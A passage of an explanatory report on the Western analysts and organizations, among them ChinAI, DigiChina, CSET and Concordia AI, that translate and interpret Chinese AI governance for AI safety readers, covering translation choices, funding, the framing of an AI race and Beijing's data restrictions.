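# Analysts and Organizations That Interpret Chinese AI Governance for Western Safety Audiences

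## Why Western safety researchers depend on a few interpreters

Chinese AI governance is the mix of laws, technical standards, Party decisions, expert advice and company commitments that shapes how people in China build and use artificial intelligence. It matters abroad because China and the United States do most of the world's AI development. Western researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, want to know whether the Chinese government worries about the same dangers they do and whether cooperation with it could work. Few of them read Chinese, so their views on both questions come largely from interpreters, meaning the analysts, newsletters and organizations that translate or explain Chinese AI policy for readers outside China.

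Information about AI flows much more easily from English into Chinese than the other way. Many Chinese developers read English-language papers and even co-author them, while very few Western practitioners can keep up with what is published in Chinese, even on the open internet. Michael Chui made this observation in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, a podcast interview from around 2021, and his co-host Anna Bernasek compared the situation to a one-way mirror. Chui said that his own institute's English reports appeared on the Chinese social network Weibo well before it could finish an official translation. TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76 US vs China AI asymmetries with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) credited the same complaint to Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, who had raised it years before.

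Ding, the guest on both podcasts, translates Chinese writing about AI for the newsletter ChinAI. He told Chui that the asymmetry was "the whole bet behind the newsletter". He thought the gap was closing a little, though people still translated far less out of Chinese than into it.

Machine translation has lowered the barrier since then, though for a while it made odd mistakes. Ding's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, from early 2024, passed on a working translator's example, the phrase "limited evidence". In academic English it means that the evidence is too thin to support the claim, but Google Translate and ChatGPT both produced Chinese that meant there was evidence, with some limits. Today's models would probably get this right. Fluent output still leaves a problem that Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025) point to in *China x AI Reference list*. The choice of one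 stock phrase over another in an official text can carry a meaning that only people who know the Party's vocabulary will notice. Readers also have to know which documents to translate. Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* describes regulation scattered across agencies and more technical, policy and standards material than any one group can follow. As a result, it says, people often discuss international coordination with an incomplete or outdated picture of what the Chinese side is doing.

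### The interpreters and who pays them

Ding's *ChinAI* is the main translation newsletter and passed its 360th issue in 2026. Ding, now a political scientist at George Washington University, gives every reader the same content and asks those who can afford it to pay voluntarily. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, has published translations and commentary since 2017. Its major funder is the Ford Foundation, and it earlier received money from an AI ethics initiative of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab.

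Two think tanks come up repeatedly: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. CSET runs a large translation programme and publishes guides to the translations, such as *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*. Carnegie's China AI Initiative, led by Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, explains how Chinese policy is made. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, combines translation with commentary and debate.

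Bridging organizations work inside both the Chinese and the Western AI safety communities and carry information and contacts between them. The best known is Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. In *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its English newsletter, Concordia AI described itself as independent and said it took no money from any government or political group, without naming a funder. The Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit, works toward international cooperation on extreme AI risks and publishes the bulletin mentioned above.

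These people also read, cite and recruit one another. The reference list, for example, is probably the fullest English guide to the subject, and it cites Concordia's reports in section after section. One of its compilers, Gabriel Wagner, was by 2026 a regular author of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, and another, Saad Siddiqui, had written for ChinAI. Ding commented on drafts. None of this is improper, and the compilers are open about the limits of their list, but a newcomer who consults four sources may not be getting four independent opinions.

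### Which Chinese documents carry weight

Chinese texts about AI differ enormously in authority, and binding regulations have the most. In a conference talk, *AI Policy in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia listed three, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads most of this regulation. A later regulation, on AI companions, bars companies from offering minors a virtual partner or family member, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

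Calling China's AI standards "voluntary" can be misleading. A committee known as TC260 writes many of the country's AI safety and security standards, including a national standard for generative AI that took effect in November 2025. The standard's introduction ties it to the procedure by which companies file their models with the state. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) explains that no model can launch legally in China until it has gone through that filing and met the CAC's standards. TC260 also issues looser guidance, such as its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which was followed by a second version a year later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) stresses that the second version is not binding, but says it may well preview binding standards.

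Party documents have great authority but very little detail. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party leadership that sets strategic direction, called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Ng considered this one of the strongest public signals of concern among top leaders, but said it remained to be seen how officials would carry it out. The published summary of a Politburo study session in April 2025 was more concrete, mentioning monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* ranked this among the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level document so far.

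Think-tank reports, scholars' essays and company pledges are not binding, but they can still be informative. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that scholars are worth reading because policy does not all come down from Xi Jinping, so the ideas of leading scientists give clues to what officials may do later. Some of these ideas do not become policy, or at least not soon. In August 2023 legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law, and Concordia reported it under a heading that called it the first preview of China's AI Law. The text under the heading was more careful, describing the drafters as non-governmental, and a footnote added that observers did not generally consider the academy a key actor in AI policy. Almost two years later, Wagner and colleagues reported that the legislature's latest plan included no intention to draft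 an AI law in 2025.

Seventeen Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments in December 2024. According to China Media Project, ten of them also had input into the generative AI standard, so it is reasonable to read the commitments and the standard together.

A document's rank matters because the same body can seem worried or unworried depending on which of its papers a reader picks up. In February 2024, TC260 issued a technical document that advised AI providers to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and misuse for biological or chemical weapons. In May, it released the first draft of a national standard based on that document, which had more authority but omitted the long-term risks. In September, its governance framework discussed them extensively. Ng described this sequence to her audience. The final standard, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety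 Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), lists 31 risks in its appendix, but loss of control over AI and help with building weapons are not among them. Analysts can therefore quote either the framework or the standard accurately and leave their readers with opposite impressions.

The second framework is also harder to interpret because its intended audience is unclear. It is more likely to reflect officials' real thinking and lead to rules if they wrote it for Chinese agencies and companies than if they wrote it mainly as diplomacy for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer think the audience was mainly domestic, because the first version quickly led to Chinese standards and the CAC launched the second at a domestic cybersecurity event even though a United Nations meeting was only a week away.

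### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists try to keep these apart, using "safety" roughly for accidents and systems that behave in unintended ways, and "security" for attackers and sabotage. In official usage, *anquan* also extends to the political security of the state.

The translation of the generative AI standard's title affects what Western readers expect from it. The English title supplied with the Chinese original begins "Basic security requirements". CSET's translation begins "Basic Safety Requirements" because, according to a translator's note, the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. A Western reader who sees "security" in the title expects something about hacking, or perhaps about the state, while one who sees "safety" expects something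 like the work of an AI company's safety team. The contents don't match either expectation very well. The list of risks opens with violations of "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power, and later includes discrimination, breaches of privacy, disclosure of other people's trade secrets and unreliable answers in medical services.

No consistent rule would fix this. TC260 itself chose "security" for the standard and later "safety" for the English text of its framework. CSET uses "Model Training Safety" for one heading and "Model Environment Security" for another, which is sensible in context. Some interpreters use both words. In *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding kept both in the title of a report by CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, and Concordia has written "safe/secure" when translating an official's essay. The slash is clumsy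 but accurate, and others can easily drop it when they repeat the phrase.

### Five points where the picture can tilt

An interpreter can mislead without writing anything false. This can happen at five points, and outsiders can check some of them much better than others.

The first is the choice of texts and of what to quote from them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covered a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability. The same report ranked that risk as a medium-to-low priority because it judged the risk unlikely in the near term. Concordia included both points. Quoting only one would have made Beijing's advisers seem either alarmed or unworried, depending on which was quoted.

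Translation is the second point, and the easiest to check, since CSET and others link to the Chinese originals. The framing around a translation deserves as much attention as the wording. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* came with an introduction that described the draft standard as primarily a means of stopping AI from generating content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The introduction to CSET's translation of the final version omits that description, discusses best practices for training data, and expresses doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable. The final text is longer and more detailed, so some change of emphasis makes sense, but political content still heads its list of risks. Wagner and colleagues warn that even official English versions sometimes differ from the Chinese in meaningful ways.

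Interpreters also decide how much authority to credit to a source. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned of human extinction from AI, sits on an expert committee of China's science ministry. Concordia introduced him in 2023 as a leading academic adviser to the Chinese government. When he joined a panel at the US Capitol in April 2026, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, called him and fellow panelist Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor, "Chinese government affiliates". Both labels have a basis in fact, but "adviser" suggests that officials listen to him, while "affiliate" suggests that he speaks for them. It is hard to establish from outside which is closer to the truth.

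Fourth, these interpreters depend on access. Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues, unofficial talks without government participants, between American and Chinese experts. Concordia has its office in Beijing. Both can learn things that documents alone would not reveal, and both stand to lose access if their Chinese counterparts take offence. This is not evidence that either has held anything back, but readers would be unable to tell if they had. Access has also become scarcer, and so more valuable. *Researching China in Hard Times* reports that foreign scholars find even basic statistics and Chinese academic journals harder to reach, and that new national security rules could expose them to penalties for collecting data.

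The fifth is funding, which applies to critics of Beijing as much as to anyone. Alex Colville, who wrote the China Media Project article, also co-wrote *Guided Intelligence*, a report on China's AI strategy and information control, with Yang and colleagues. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a government body that counters foreign influence campaigns, paid for it. The report discloses this and states that its authors are responsible for the conclusions. Readers can therefore take the funder into account, which Concordia's statement doesn't let them do because it only rules out some funders.

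### Skeptics and enthusiasts

Which of these points worries a reader most tends to depend on their view of engaging with China at all. An engagement skeptic thinks that talks or joint safety work with China bring little and expose the West to manipulation or loss of advantage. Skeptics can accept that Chinese scientists are sincere but doubt that they can constrain the Party, or think, as the Bitcoin Policy Institute does, that the real choice is between American AI and Chinese AI. They suspect interpreters of picking out the reassuring documents, translating the protection of the regime as "safety", and presenting people with state positions as independent scholars.

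China Media Project shares part of that suspicion. Colville argues that key aspects of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies, and that Western readers have been too quick to see their own concerns in the phrase. But he is only partly a skeptic, since he thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue about catastrophic risks.

Engagement enthusiasts think that safety cooperation with China is feasible and needed, and that hostile framing blocks it. The introduction to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with two members of Concordia, argues that AI safety in China is much more advanced than most people appreciate, and that international coordination is quite possible because the government and the AI community there know about the risks. The inference from awareness to coordination is weak,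 because two governments can fear the same risks and still not trust each other enough to act on them.

Enthusiasts complain that some interpreters read Chinese policy as the plan of a single rival bent on supremacy. Wagner and colleagues make this charge against a 2022 CSET report on advanced AI research in China. They say the report implied that China wants AGI in order to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, but that a closer reading of the policies it quoted suggests a more commercial aim of increasing Chinese firms' market share in new industries. They also object that the report treated a range of government and private actors as one and misdescribed the research of particular laboratories. They single out several influential Western essays as well, because these assume an AI arms race with China and help to spread the idea.

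## DigiChina and CSET: university translators and the uses made of their translations

DigiChina and CSET, both based at American universities, translate Chinese policy documents and publish them for free. DigiChina is a loose network of specialists whose editor has long warned against talk of an "AI arms race". CSET is a security think tank, and several people who had been colleagues there later worked on the Biden administration's controls on chip exports to China. Supporters of engagement with China therefore accuse CSET, much more than DigiChina, of making China look like a threat. Yet DigiChina translated the 2017 Chinese government plan that is most often blamed for starting the talk of a race.

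### How DigiChina works

DigiChina started informally in 2017, when a few people at think tanks, consultancies and universities wanted to explain Chinese laws and official language to readers who knew no Chinese. They took the idea to New America, a Washington think tank, and Graham Webster became the coordinator. He was then at Yale Law School's China Center and had worked as a journalist and on Track 2 dialogues. He described the project's origins in *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, a Stanford Cyber Policy Center interview from around 2020. By then DigiChina had moved to Stanford, with New America as a partner, and had published more than 80 translations and analyses by over 40 contributors.

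DigiChina has had modest funding. Webster said the Ford Foundation's grant would "keep the lights on for two years", and he hoped to raise more for in-house staff. People with jobs elsewhere have done much of the work. DigiChina's *Translation* of a three-year AI action plan issued in December 2017, for example, was by Paul Triolo of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, and Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence. Webster edited their text.

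DigiChina could work very fast. It published an English version of China's draft rules on generative AI on 12 April 2023, a day after the CAC released them. It could also be careful about a document's official status. When Chinese legal scholars published their model AI law that August, DigiChina called it an "expert proposal", a safer label than the "first preview" of China's AI Law in Concordia's heading.

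DigiChina has translated less since then. In the podcast interview *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan* (2025), Webster told Hendrix that translation had become "a little less important" to the project. He gave no reason, though better machine translation is an obvious candidate. DigiChina's newsletter went out six times between January and August 2023, twice in 2024, and twice in the first five months of 2025. The project published a long report on China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in December 2025 and was still active in 2026.

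DigiChina now mainly publishes forums, in which several specialists write short answers to the same question. Its *Forum* (2026) on China's new five-year plan came out in March, and contributors included Triolo and Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations. Another followed in July, after Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" over AI in a speech at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai.

Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on that speech disagreed about how much it meant. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, noted that Xi was not previously known to have mentioned this risk for AI specifically. She still found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) in the way that the international safety community does. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a "subtle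 but meaningful posture shift" toward safety, but left open whether it was strategic or opportunistic. The full forum conveys this uncertainty, but a selective quotation could make the speech seem more or less significant.

### What the 2017 plan says about 2030

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Webster, Triolo, Kania and Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands had translated the full text into English by 1 August. They took responsibility for any errors and invited corrections by e-mail. In October 2018 Webster changed "Next Generation" in the title to "New Generation" and made no other changes to the translation.

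The plan has three steps. By 2020 China's AI should keep pace with the most advanced countries, and by 2025 some of its technologies should lead the world. By 2030 China should lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications and be, in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), "the world's primary AI innovation center". The target size of the core AI industry rises from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

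The 2030 goal named no rival, but the plan itself used competitive language elsewhere. It called AI "a new focus of international competition" and urged China to seize the strategic initiative, gain a first-mover advantage and "occupy the commanding heights" of the technology. It also called for civilian and military researchers to share results. The plan acknowledged that China lagged behind developed countries and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It listed job losses and invasions of privacy among AI's possible harms, and called for development that was "safe, reliable, and controllable".

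DigiChina's translation may have made the 2030 goal sound slightly more aggressive than it was. The Chinese adjective *zhuyao* (主要) can mean "main" or "major", and because Chinese has no articles, a translator must choose between "the" and "a". DigiChina's "the world's primary" centre leaves room for only one. Xinhua, China's state news agency, uses softer wording in *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024), where the aim is to become "a major global AI innovation center" and, a few lines later, "the world's major" one. "Major" allows for several such centres, which makes the goal a good deal less alarming.

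A second, smaller difference is that DigiChina left out the word *zongti* (总体), meaning "overall", from the Chinese sentence. China Justice Observer's *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a short English summary on a legal website, kept it in the statement that Chinese AI will "generally be world-leading".

Both choices are defensible. "Primary" is a normal translation of *zhuyao*, and by 2024 Xinhua had its own reasons to sound modest in English. But both choices make the goal sound more absolute, though the ambition to lead the world is in every version, Chinese and English.

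### How the plan became proof of a race

Matt Sheehan, now at Carnegie, described how Americans reacted to China's AI plan in MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, saw the plan as proof that China could soon pull ahead of the United States. Senior military officers and AI entrepreneurs cited it as evidence that America was falling behind in this century's "space race".

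Sheehan also counted that, in English, the strategic objectives, including the 2030 goal, take up 530 words, while the section on tasks takes up 6,704 and covers topics such as smart parcel sorting, maritime robots and smart fisheries. He thought the longer section mattered more because it worked as a "wish list". Beijing named the technologies it wanted, and ambitious local officials then chose some to subsidize or buy in the hope of promotion. One district police bureau in Beijing, for example, spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people through security cameras. Private companies did most of the work. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, written for DigiChina, that the largest of these companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

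The translators had given similar warnings when they published the text. Their companion essay, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), offered three separate readings. Creemers wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot", since it had no single clear objective and resembled a list for Santa. He thought its drafters were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, so it was an error to see it merely as "a Chinese ploy for world domination". Triolo and Webster thought the science ministry, which was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant, had helped shape the plan. Kania took its ambitions more seriously, pointing to its detail and funding. She thought China might lead the world in AI, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process".

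A reader who wanted evidence of an AI race could therefore accurately quote Kania, one of the translators. But she also reported the weaknesses acknowledged in the plan, and people who cited the 2030 goal rarely mentioned them.

People who reposted or summarized the translation itself mostly didn't distort it much. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute reposted the full text in *In Their Own Words*, along with New America's introduction, which calls the plan "aspirational". DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy*, a page at George Washington University, credits the New America translation and summarizes the plan's four principles, including that the market should dominate.

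Much of the exaggeration is in looser paraphrases. *China's AI Ambitions*, from the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, described the target as China becoming "the dominant global player" by 2030. *Beijing's AI Strategy*, a Council on Foreign Relations blog post, called the plan's approach an "opening salvo in the global race to dominate AI". In DigiChina's translation, the 2030 goal is ambitious, to lead and to be the primary centre, but it does not include dominating other countries. Academic papers could be even further removed from the text. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, says China claims to be "world leader in AI" in 2030, citing a news site rather than a translation of the plan.

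Selective quotation therefore affected how people used the plan far more than translation did. If DigiChina had written "a major AI innovation center", Schmidt could still have cited the ambition to lead the world, and the people who wrote "dominant" were not using DigiChina's words. The translators had little influence on how people used the text. They published their caveats the same day as the translation, but in a separate essay that others could ignore. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* later said that the plan's drafters might admit their targets were "educated guesses".

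### CSET's translations and its money

CSET opened at Georgetown in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs the foundation, whose main concerns include global catastrophic risks. The foundation has also funded a good deal of AI safety work, so many of the safety researchers who read CSET's translations share a funder with CSET.

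CSET's translation programme runs more like a publishing house than DigiChina's network of contributors does, with a contractor producing the English and Murphy editing it. The translations include translator's notes on terms that would mislead an outsider. According to one note, Chinese "social organizations" all have at least a quasi-official character, because they must register with the government and accept oversight from it or the Party. Many Western readers would otherwise assume they were independent charities.

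CSET's translation of China's draft rules on ethics reviews for AI, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), shows the programme's strengths and its main weakness. Under the draft, universities and companies that do AI work with ethical risks would set up review committees or pay an outside centre to do the reviews. A committee would normally have 30 days to approve a project, reject it or ask for changes. It would check whether the system is biased, whether users can control it and intervene, and whether records show who is responsible when something goes wrong. Projects on a special list would need a second review by outside experts.

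CSET's one-sentence introduction says the committees must make sure that AI neither puts human lives at risk nor undermines "the Communist Party-led social order". The second half has a basis in the draft, which includes "public order" among its areas of risk and puts AI systems able to mobilize public opinion on the special list. But most of the points that reviewers must focus on, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, would be familiar to a Western ethics board. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*, a news item based on the same translation, describes the committees, deadlines and special list in some detail but does not mention the Party, so readers of the two summaries could easily think they described different rules.

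The weakness of CSET's translations is that they are slow. The Chinese ministries published the draft in August 2025, and CSET's translation is dated 12 May 2026, nine months later. By then the draft was out of date. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reported that ten government agencies had issued the final measures in early April, and CSET told its readers that it was still translating those. The title had also changed, from "ethics management services" to "ethical review and services". CSET took longer with China's general rules on science ethics reviews, which became public in October 2023. Its translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), followed a year and a half later.

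A researcher who cites a CSET translation should therefore check whether the document is still in force. It is also worth opening CSET's own copy for the translators' notes, which are often what a reader who doesn't know Chinese most needs. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, reuses the translations, but its copy of the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* carries a notice that it may omit these notes.

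### Beijing closes its databases

In spring 2023, many foreign researchers lost access to Chinese databases they had used for years. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that American think tanks were part of the reason. According to Bloomberg's *China limits data after US research spurred alarm, WSJ says*, senior Chinese officials were alarmed that reports by CSET and CNAS had used public Chinese sources to study sensitive subjects, such as cooperation between private companies and the military.

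*China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023), an issue of ChinaTalk, quoted the Journal's account at length. The Journal's sources singled out two CSET publications. "Silicon Twist", from June 2022, analysed thousands of purchasing records to find out how the Chinese military obtained American-designed AI chips, and described steps Washington could take to stop it. The other catalogued Chinese programmes for recruiting scientists and students. The sources also mentioned a CNAS fellow's 2019 testimony to a US congressional commission. Schneider identified the fellow as Kania, the co-translator of the 2017 plan. Some Chinese officials told the Journal that Washington think tanks had mined China's open data to help justify a hard-line policy, including limits on selling technology to Chinese companies.

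The reports can't be the whole explanation. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) traced the restrictions to September 2022, when the CAC began enforcing rules that required reviews of major data exports. In the same months the authorities raided or questioned foreign consulting firms, and the legislature widened the definition of espionage. A CSET spokeswoman told the Journal that the centre had no insight into what triggered the restrictions. The Journal's sources may well have been right that the reports sped up the restrictions, but all of them were anonymous, and Beijing had a broader campaign under way.

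Foreign users of CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, lost access to dissertations, conference proceedings, census data and statistical yearbooks. Qichacha, a company register that US government reports had relied on, began requiring a Chinese phone number, so readers could no longer easily check the evidence in those reports. Some researchers got around the barriers with virtual private networks or by buying files on the shopping site Taobao. Straton Papagianneas, who was studying technology and governance in China at Leiden University, said he could still use the parts of CNKI he needed most. Taylor Loeb of the research firm Trivium China thought the loss of research inside China was a bigger problem than the loss of any database. Such research had been getting harder since before the pandemic.

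Schneider also pointed out that the Chinese state still has to publish its policies, because its own officials and companies need to read them. The restrictions therefore did more damage to studies like "Silicon Twist", which depend on procurement and company records, than to translations of laws and standards. Foreigners could still read Beijing's policies, but probably found it harder to check what people actually did.

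CSET and its defenders replied to the Chinese complaint by arguing that secrecy would worsen foreign opinion. CSET called the loss of CNKI dismaying in *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese* and promised to carry on. Tessa Baker, another CSET spokeswoman, told The China Project that without data people would form exaggerated ideas of China's technical abilities from hearsay and anecdotes. Paul Scharre, who leads research at CNAS, argued in CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) that the restrictions made both countries less safe. Schneider, who disclosed that he was a CNAS fellow, praised the reports as careful scholarship.

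Those are good arguments for open data, but they don't answer the officials' complaint that the research helped to justify restrictions on China. An accurate report can still serve that purpose, and "Silicon Twist" suggested ways to cut off the military's supply of chips.

### The charge that these centres are too hawkish

Western critics make a similar complaint. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from spring 2026, draws on a forthcoming paper by its author with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, and Coleman Snell. The article dates American fears of losing an AI race to the 2017 plan, and says technology companies then used those fears to win defence contracts and fight regulation. Citing reporting by WIRED, it then traces key work on the October 2022 chip controls to several people who had overlapped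 at CSET and the White House science office, naming Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. It also lists CSET and RAND, another think tank with Open Philanthropy money, among the organizations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI.

Open Philanthropy also funds the critics, so its grantees evidently differ in their views of China. Transformer discloses that the foundation is its primary funder and supports the centre where the article's author works.

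Two papers besides that article quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him at length, including his view that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. He argued that many of the story's promoters stood to profit, and that the real race to AGI was between companies based mostly in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his claim that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the race narrative, and adds that China may feel forced to race if the story takes hold. All three publications draw mostly on his opinion for this claim, so they do not support it independently.

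CSET's link to the chip controls through people is solid but limited. The closest link through research is again "Silicon Twist", which appeared four months before the controls and concerned the same chips. But the critics do not show that officials relied on it, and a national commission on AI under Schmidt had already called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021. The critics object to the careers and ideas that came out of the centre, and do not accuse it of mistranslating anything.

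CSET's research also varies in how much of a threat it makes China's AI effort appear. At the end of 2019 it published a study that put Chinese government spending on AI research below the usual estimates, as The Star reported in *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019). Murphy's entry in the March 2026 forum called the five-year plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". On the other side is the 2022 report that Wagner and colleagues criticized for its account of China's interest in AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study of a single city, also uses the strong phrase "China's march to general AI". In the same DigiChina forum as Murphy, the editor Johanna Costigan noted that the new plan mentions AGI only modestly, as something to explore, and that the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose" AI.

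CSET does not appear to have replied directly to the charge that it contributes to threat narratives and chip controls. Its 2023 statements responded to Beijing rather than to the enthusiasts, and Baker's warning about exaggerated perceptions came closest to a reply. Some people in AI safety would also reject the idea that supporting chip controls counts against a research centre. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter controls, according to the Transformer article.

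The specialists on DigiChina's side of the argument are more moderate than the word "fiction" suggests. Jeffrey Ding, who often corrects race claims, told Klotz in *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* that the arms-race metaphor persists partly because AI fits easily into the old story of US-Soviet rivalry. The race to AGI is mostly a Western invention, but the broader idea of an AI race is not purely Western. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, pointed out in the March 2026 forum that the Chinese plan, much like its American counterpart, uses military metaphors and refers to "fierce international competition".

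Webster takes a middle position too. He told Hendrix that he found parts of the American race rhetoric xenophobic, and that the idea of a superintelligence breaking out and killing everyone was "fun sci-fi stuff" that nobody needed to take very seriously. Safety researchers who rely on DigiChina should know that its editor holds this view of superintelligence, which most of them do not share. But he also disagreed with people who dismiss the rivalry altogether, since both countries' militaries are building capabilities they might use against each other. He wanted Americans who talk about competing with China to say what they are competing over.

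## Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter

DigiChina and CSET mostly translate what the Chinese state publishes. Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI also includes industry gossip, investors' essays and trade journalism, and Ding chooses and translates most of the material himself. He started the newsletter in 2018 as a doctoral student at Oxford, where he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that helped establish AI safety as a field. He later held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford, according to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*.

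Safety researchers have been part of Ding's audience from early on. In 2019 he spoke in London at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, many of whom work on risks from AI. His talk drew mainly on more than 70 issues of the newsletter. In 2025 he discussed Chinese attitudes to AI safety and whether machines could take over the translating on *Inside China's AI Strategy*, a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

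### How an issue is made

Journalists and China specialists offer on-the-ground reporting and long background knowledge, whereas Ding describes ChinAI as a bet that the people who know most about many questions about Chinese AI are already writing about them in Chinese. If so, English readers mainly lack translations. This approach works well for questions such as how a company organizes its engineers, but less well for what senior officials privately think, since the people who know rarely publish.

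A typical issue starts from one Chinese text. Ding explains where it came from, lists what struck him, links to a full or partial translation, and recommends four other things to read. He sometimes runs a ballot called "Around the Horn", in which readers choose the next text. In January 2026 they voted overwhelmingly for a CAICT report, though Ding had hoped for an article called "The People who Resist AI". He said he could always trust them to pick "the nerdy white paper". He published seven issues between the ballots of 9 March and 11 May 2026, so he probably chose the texts for most of those himself.

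Some of the money from voluntary subscriptions goes to outside contributors. Because readers fund the newsletter, Ding avoids the questions about foundation and government funding that other interpreters face, but the subscriptions don't pay for a staff. He often gets through only part of a long document before the issue is due, and he says so when that happens.

### What a year of translating taught him

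In April 2019 Ding published five lessons from his first year. Two were that a language gap separated Chinese and English readers and that Western observers consistently overrated Chinese AI, partly because of sensational journalism and interest groups, and partly because few of them knew what engineers at Chinese companies did. His best example was an essay by Li Guofei, a respected figure among Chinese investors, who had interviewed people inside the technology company Tencent. Li found that departments treated customer data as their private property, that Tencent's algorithms therefore profiled users imprecisely, and that "pitifully few" engineers worked only on improving algorithms. The essay shows why Chinese-language sources are useful, since a foreign reporter would have had trouble getting the same interviews.

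Ding also warned against sorting companies neatly into American and Chinese ones. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, for example, had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, over 500 of whom were working at large Chinese technology companies. He said the state's wish to use AI to manage society had made public security a large driver of the industry, and he named two facial-recognition companies, SenseTime and Megvii, as involved in mass surveillance in Xinjiang. But he added that the technology's limits made continuous tracking of people harder than outsiders imagined.

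The fifth lesson was that Chinese people care about the ethics of AI. Ding called it "absolutely dehumanizing" to say they don't care about privacy. He also cited two Chinese writers on more distant dangers. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had written a long essay on near-term and long-term AI safety. Zhou Zhihua, who leads a machine-learning laboratory at Nanjing University, had argued that even if "strong AI", roughly AI with a mind like a human's, is possible, researchers should stay away from it.

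The essays by Zhou and Zhao show that some people in China were thinking about long-term AI risk, but not how many agreed with them. Zhou's is the better evidence because he builds AI systems and was writing for the China Computer Federation, a professional society, so he was telling his own colleagues to leave a line of research alone. Zhao is an influential philosopher but has no obvious say over what laboratories do, and neither man was setting policy. The other lessons on Ding's list concern data, chips, cameras and careers, which suggests that long-term risk was a small part of what he had been reading. Ding made no claim about how common such concerns were, but a Western safety researcher would be more likely to remember Zhao and Zhou than Tencent's data problems.

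### Two CAICT reports in two newsletters

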